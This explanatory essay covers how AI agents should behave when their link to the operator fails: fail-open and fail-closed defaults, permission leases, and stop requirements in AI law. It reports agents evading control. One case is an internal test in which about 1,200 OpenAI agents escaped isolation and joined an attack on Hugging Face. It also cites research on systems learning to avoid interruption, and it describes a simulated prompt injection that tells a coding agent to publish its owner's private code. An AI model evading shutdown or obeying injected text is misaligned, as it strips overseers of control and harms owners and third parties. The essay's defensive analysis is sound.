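Designers seldom know how often an agent will need to be halted. If the true rate for the pricing agent could be anywhere from once in 100 hours to once in 100,000, the expected loss in a half-hour outage could be anywhere from $5,000 to $5, and designers can't use the rule to choose a default.

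A long record without emergencies may not show that they are rare. After 3,000 hours without one, an agent's true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 hours, by a common statistical rule at 95 per cent confidence. To show that continuing was the better choice, the shop would need about 7,500 hours without an emergency, or more than ten months of continuous running. A new model or tool would make much of that record irrelevant.

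Published incidents can't supply the missing data. *The Law of Stop* analyses 1,213 incidents of AI harm from a public database and finds that nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. The database can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because it doesn't record how many hours other systems ran without trouble. It also doesn't show how often someone sent a stop command that was lost.

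Limiting the harm is often easier than estimating the chance of an emergency. If the gateway rejects price cuts of more than 20 per cent and caps the number of discounted orders, a missed halt might cost at most $20,000. Even if an emergency occurred once every 100 hours, the expected loss in a half-hour outage would be $100, and the agent could reasonably continue.

The rule is hard to apply to catastrophic harm because the result can depend on a difference between probabilities that no operating record could detect. Suppose an action could cause $10 billion of damage. If the chance of a lost halt command is 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is $100 and the agent should continue under the rule. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $1,000 and the agent should stop.

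Choosing a default by its average outcome also assumes that the operator will survive to benefit from the good outcomes. A company worth $50 million cannot lose more than that, so it may count only $50 million of the harm and leave other people to bear the rest. Designers should not rely on average outcomes for actions that could cause more harm than the operator can pay for.

Sometimes stopping could be catastrophic too. *The Law of Stop* describes a hypothetical agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover. Neither stopping nor continuing is a safe default. Before the agent takes over the energy supply, the country needs a way to run the plants without it.

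### Sorting actions into classes

Designers can sort most actions by whether stopping is safe, whether somebody can undo the effects, and how fast harm builds up, instead of doing a separate calculation for each action. Whether stopping is safe comes first, because if stopping is dangerous, designers use the other two properties only to decide what the agent may do before it stops.

| Kind of action | Example | Default when the link goes silent |
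|---|---|---|
| Safe to stop, easy to undo, slow to do harm | Rewriting product descriptions | Continue for some hours, then stop |
| Safe to stop, easy to undo, quick to do harm | Locking accounts that look fraudulent | Stop within minutes |
| Safe to stop, hard to undo | Paying a supplier | Stop when a short lease ends, and queue the remaining work |
| Unsafe to stop halfway | Moving customer records | Start nothing new, finish or undo the current step within a fixed budget, then stop |
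| Harmful for as long as it is stopped | Watching a patient's oxygen level | Continue with reduced powers, and sound an alarm so that a person can take over |
| Catastrophic if wrong | Changing the chemical dose in a city's water | Require fresh approval for every action, so that silence blocks it |

An action that nobody has classified should fail closed, because the designers have not considered what it could do. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this as their first reason for refusing by default.

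One agent's work can fall into several classes. During an outage, the pricing agent could keep collecting competitors' prices and drafting changes, but not publish them. It might also keep permission to restore yesterday's prices, if the designers had checked that this was safe. The gateway has to treat these as separate actions. If it checks only for a general permission to edit the product database, it can't let the agent restore yesterday's prices while blocking it from publishing new ones.

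Designers can sometimes move an action into a safer class by delaying its irreversible effect. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, proposes that the law require such a delay for actions that could do enough harm to justify it, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. A storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, for example. A bank could hold each transfer for an hour before settling it, so that a stop command arriving half an hour late could still prevent the loss.

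A hold protects against a longer outage only if it doesn't expire on its own. If the bank automatically sends the money after an hour without hearing from the operator, the transfer still fails open, but an hour later. For a large payment, the bank could instead hold the money until it receives a second message to release it.

### Permissions that shrink in steps

Leases of different lengths can put these defaults into practice. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a system for this. Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. In the elastic version, an agent has a small permanent set of permissions, called its baseline, and borrows others on leases. More powerful permissions have shorter leases:

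longest lease = 60 minutes ÷ power

As an illustration, the authors suggest power weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. With these weights, a read permission can last 60 minutes, a write permission 20 minutes and an administrative permission just under seven.

Suppose an agent takes out an administrative lease, a write lease and a read lease, then loses contact with the service that issues them. It loses administrative permission within seven minutes, write access after 20 minutes and read access after an hour. The credentials must expire with the leases, or the agent will keep its access.

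The agent's baseline permissions do not expire, so actions that rely only on them fail open. In the main example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding agent's baseline only lets it read problem reports on two public software projects. The system can suggest adding a permission to the baseline if the agent borrows it often. If the owner agrees, an action that used to fail closed will fail open, so the owner should consider what the agent could do with the permission during a long outage. Parkinson and colleagues also allow for a policy that forbids the agent from permanently holding some permissions, even if it may borrow them.

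Reading and writing are rather broad classes, however. The formula accounts for how much an action can change, but not how quickly an agent can repeat it. A 20-minute write permission would let the invoice agent pay 200 invoices after a lost halt, compared with about six under its 35-second lease.

Reading can also do serious harm when an agent is able to publish what it reads. The paper simulates an attack in which a false instruction, hidden in a public problem report, tells the coding agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent gets one-hour leases to read eight private projects. The leases alone would not have protected the code. The system blocks publication under a separate rule that no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out. The rule still applies after a read lease expires, since the agent may remember what it has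 read.

The system also deducts from a budget for every minute that the agent holds a borrowed permission. The deduction grows with repeated requests and as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the simulation, the budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the agent loses all eight read permissions 42 to 49 minutes early.

These results come from a short simulation with settings the authors chose to make the behaviour visible. They have not tested the system with real agents. They also acknowledge that a budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but not how much harm it does, because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. If the misuse of a permission could not be undone, they would either forbid that permission or require approval for each use. No approval can arrive while the link is down, so those actions stop without a timer.

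### Should every action have the same default?

One argument for having agents fail open in general is that network faults are common and lost stop commands are rare. An agent that loses its link is also still bound by its other limits, such as its spending cap and list of approved suppliers. If those limits are tight enough, half an hour without supervision does little damage.

False stops, on the other hand, are certain to cause harm, and many at once can cause far more harm than the same number of separate stops. When a shared fault stops 1,000 agents, there may be nobody to take over their work, as when hundreds of driverless taxis needed help at once in San Francisco. This problem gets worse as agents do more essential work. Staff who face repeated false stops may also install unrecorded bypasses, so the system fails open without the limits its designers would have chosen.

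One argument for always failing closed is that the estimates may be unreliable. Whoever chooses the default usually bears all the harm from a false stop and notices it at once, whereas much of the harm from a missed halt may fall on others. That person therefore has a reason to underestimate the risk of a missed halt. Perez sees a similar weakness in laws that let a company judge for itself whether its system has become dangerous enough to stop.

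Sorting actions into classes adds more ways to make mistakes, because actions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. In another of Perez's scenarios, an assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, and no step justifies a halt on its own. A single rule for all actions is also easier to test, because an engineer can unplug the link and check that everything stops.

The agent's incentives strengthen this case. An agent determined to finish its task has a reason to break its link if it can do more while the link is down, and a reason to keep the link working if it can do less. Perez cites research by Orseau and Armstrong showing that a learning system can learn from interruptions to avoid or seek them.

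Agents have also defeated controls outside academic experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A rule for what agents do when they receive no commands would not have helped before OpenAI knew it needed to stop them, but the case shows why designers should not assume that agents won't bypass their controls.

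The obvious objection to always failing closed is that an agent monitoring a patient does harm by stopping. A supporter can reply that a hospital should not depend on an agent for this. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service when AI is interrupted, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. The agent can stop safely if such a backup exists, but otherwise a failed link could make it stop and leave the patient unwatched.

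Because the estimates are doubtful, an action should fail closed unless its designers can explain why stopping would do more harm than continuing, what limits the damage if the agent continues, and when the exception ends. Losing contact should never give an agent a permission it lacked before, so that it gains nothing by breaking the link.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for a way to stop an AI system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use the button. Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans, but only as an optional way to make a system robust.

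Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would probably fall into neither group.

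US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Lieu argues that the government has no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Congress has not passed it, and Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in November.

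The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, such as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. A company that violated the emergency provisions could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

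Because stopping a system can also cause harm, the bill would make the Secretary consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require gentler options, such as slowing the system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup.

A company would have to confirm that it had carried out an order, and the Secretary would verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. A missing confirmation could therefore show that an order had not reached the company. But the bill does not specify what an agent should do if it does not receive the company's own command. Interference with a shutdown instruction would count as an incident and could justify another order, though a network fault that lost the instruction probably would not.

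Perez's survey covers forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements for a stop:

- the EU's AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's 2023 measures on generative AI and its 2026 measures on human-like AI
- South Korea's two framework acts, on intelligent informatization and on AI
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and the Korean act on informatization provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. In Korea, the head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

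The stop provisions in these seven instruments specify who may order a stop or who must carry it out. None specifies what a system should do when a stop command does not arrive, so its designers must choose the default.

Perez proposes new emergency powers under which each government order to stop an agent would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. This would protect companies from indefinite bans, but if engineers copied the expiry date into the halt command, the agent would restart if a renewal message were lost. Perez would also have each order name who may certify that the conditions for resuming have been met, and the enforcement point can keep the halt in force until that person certifies this.
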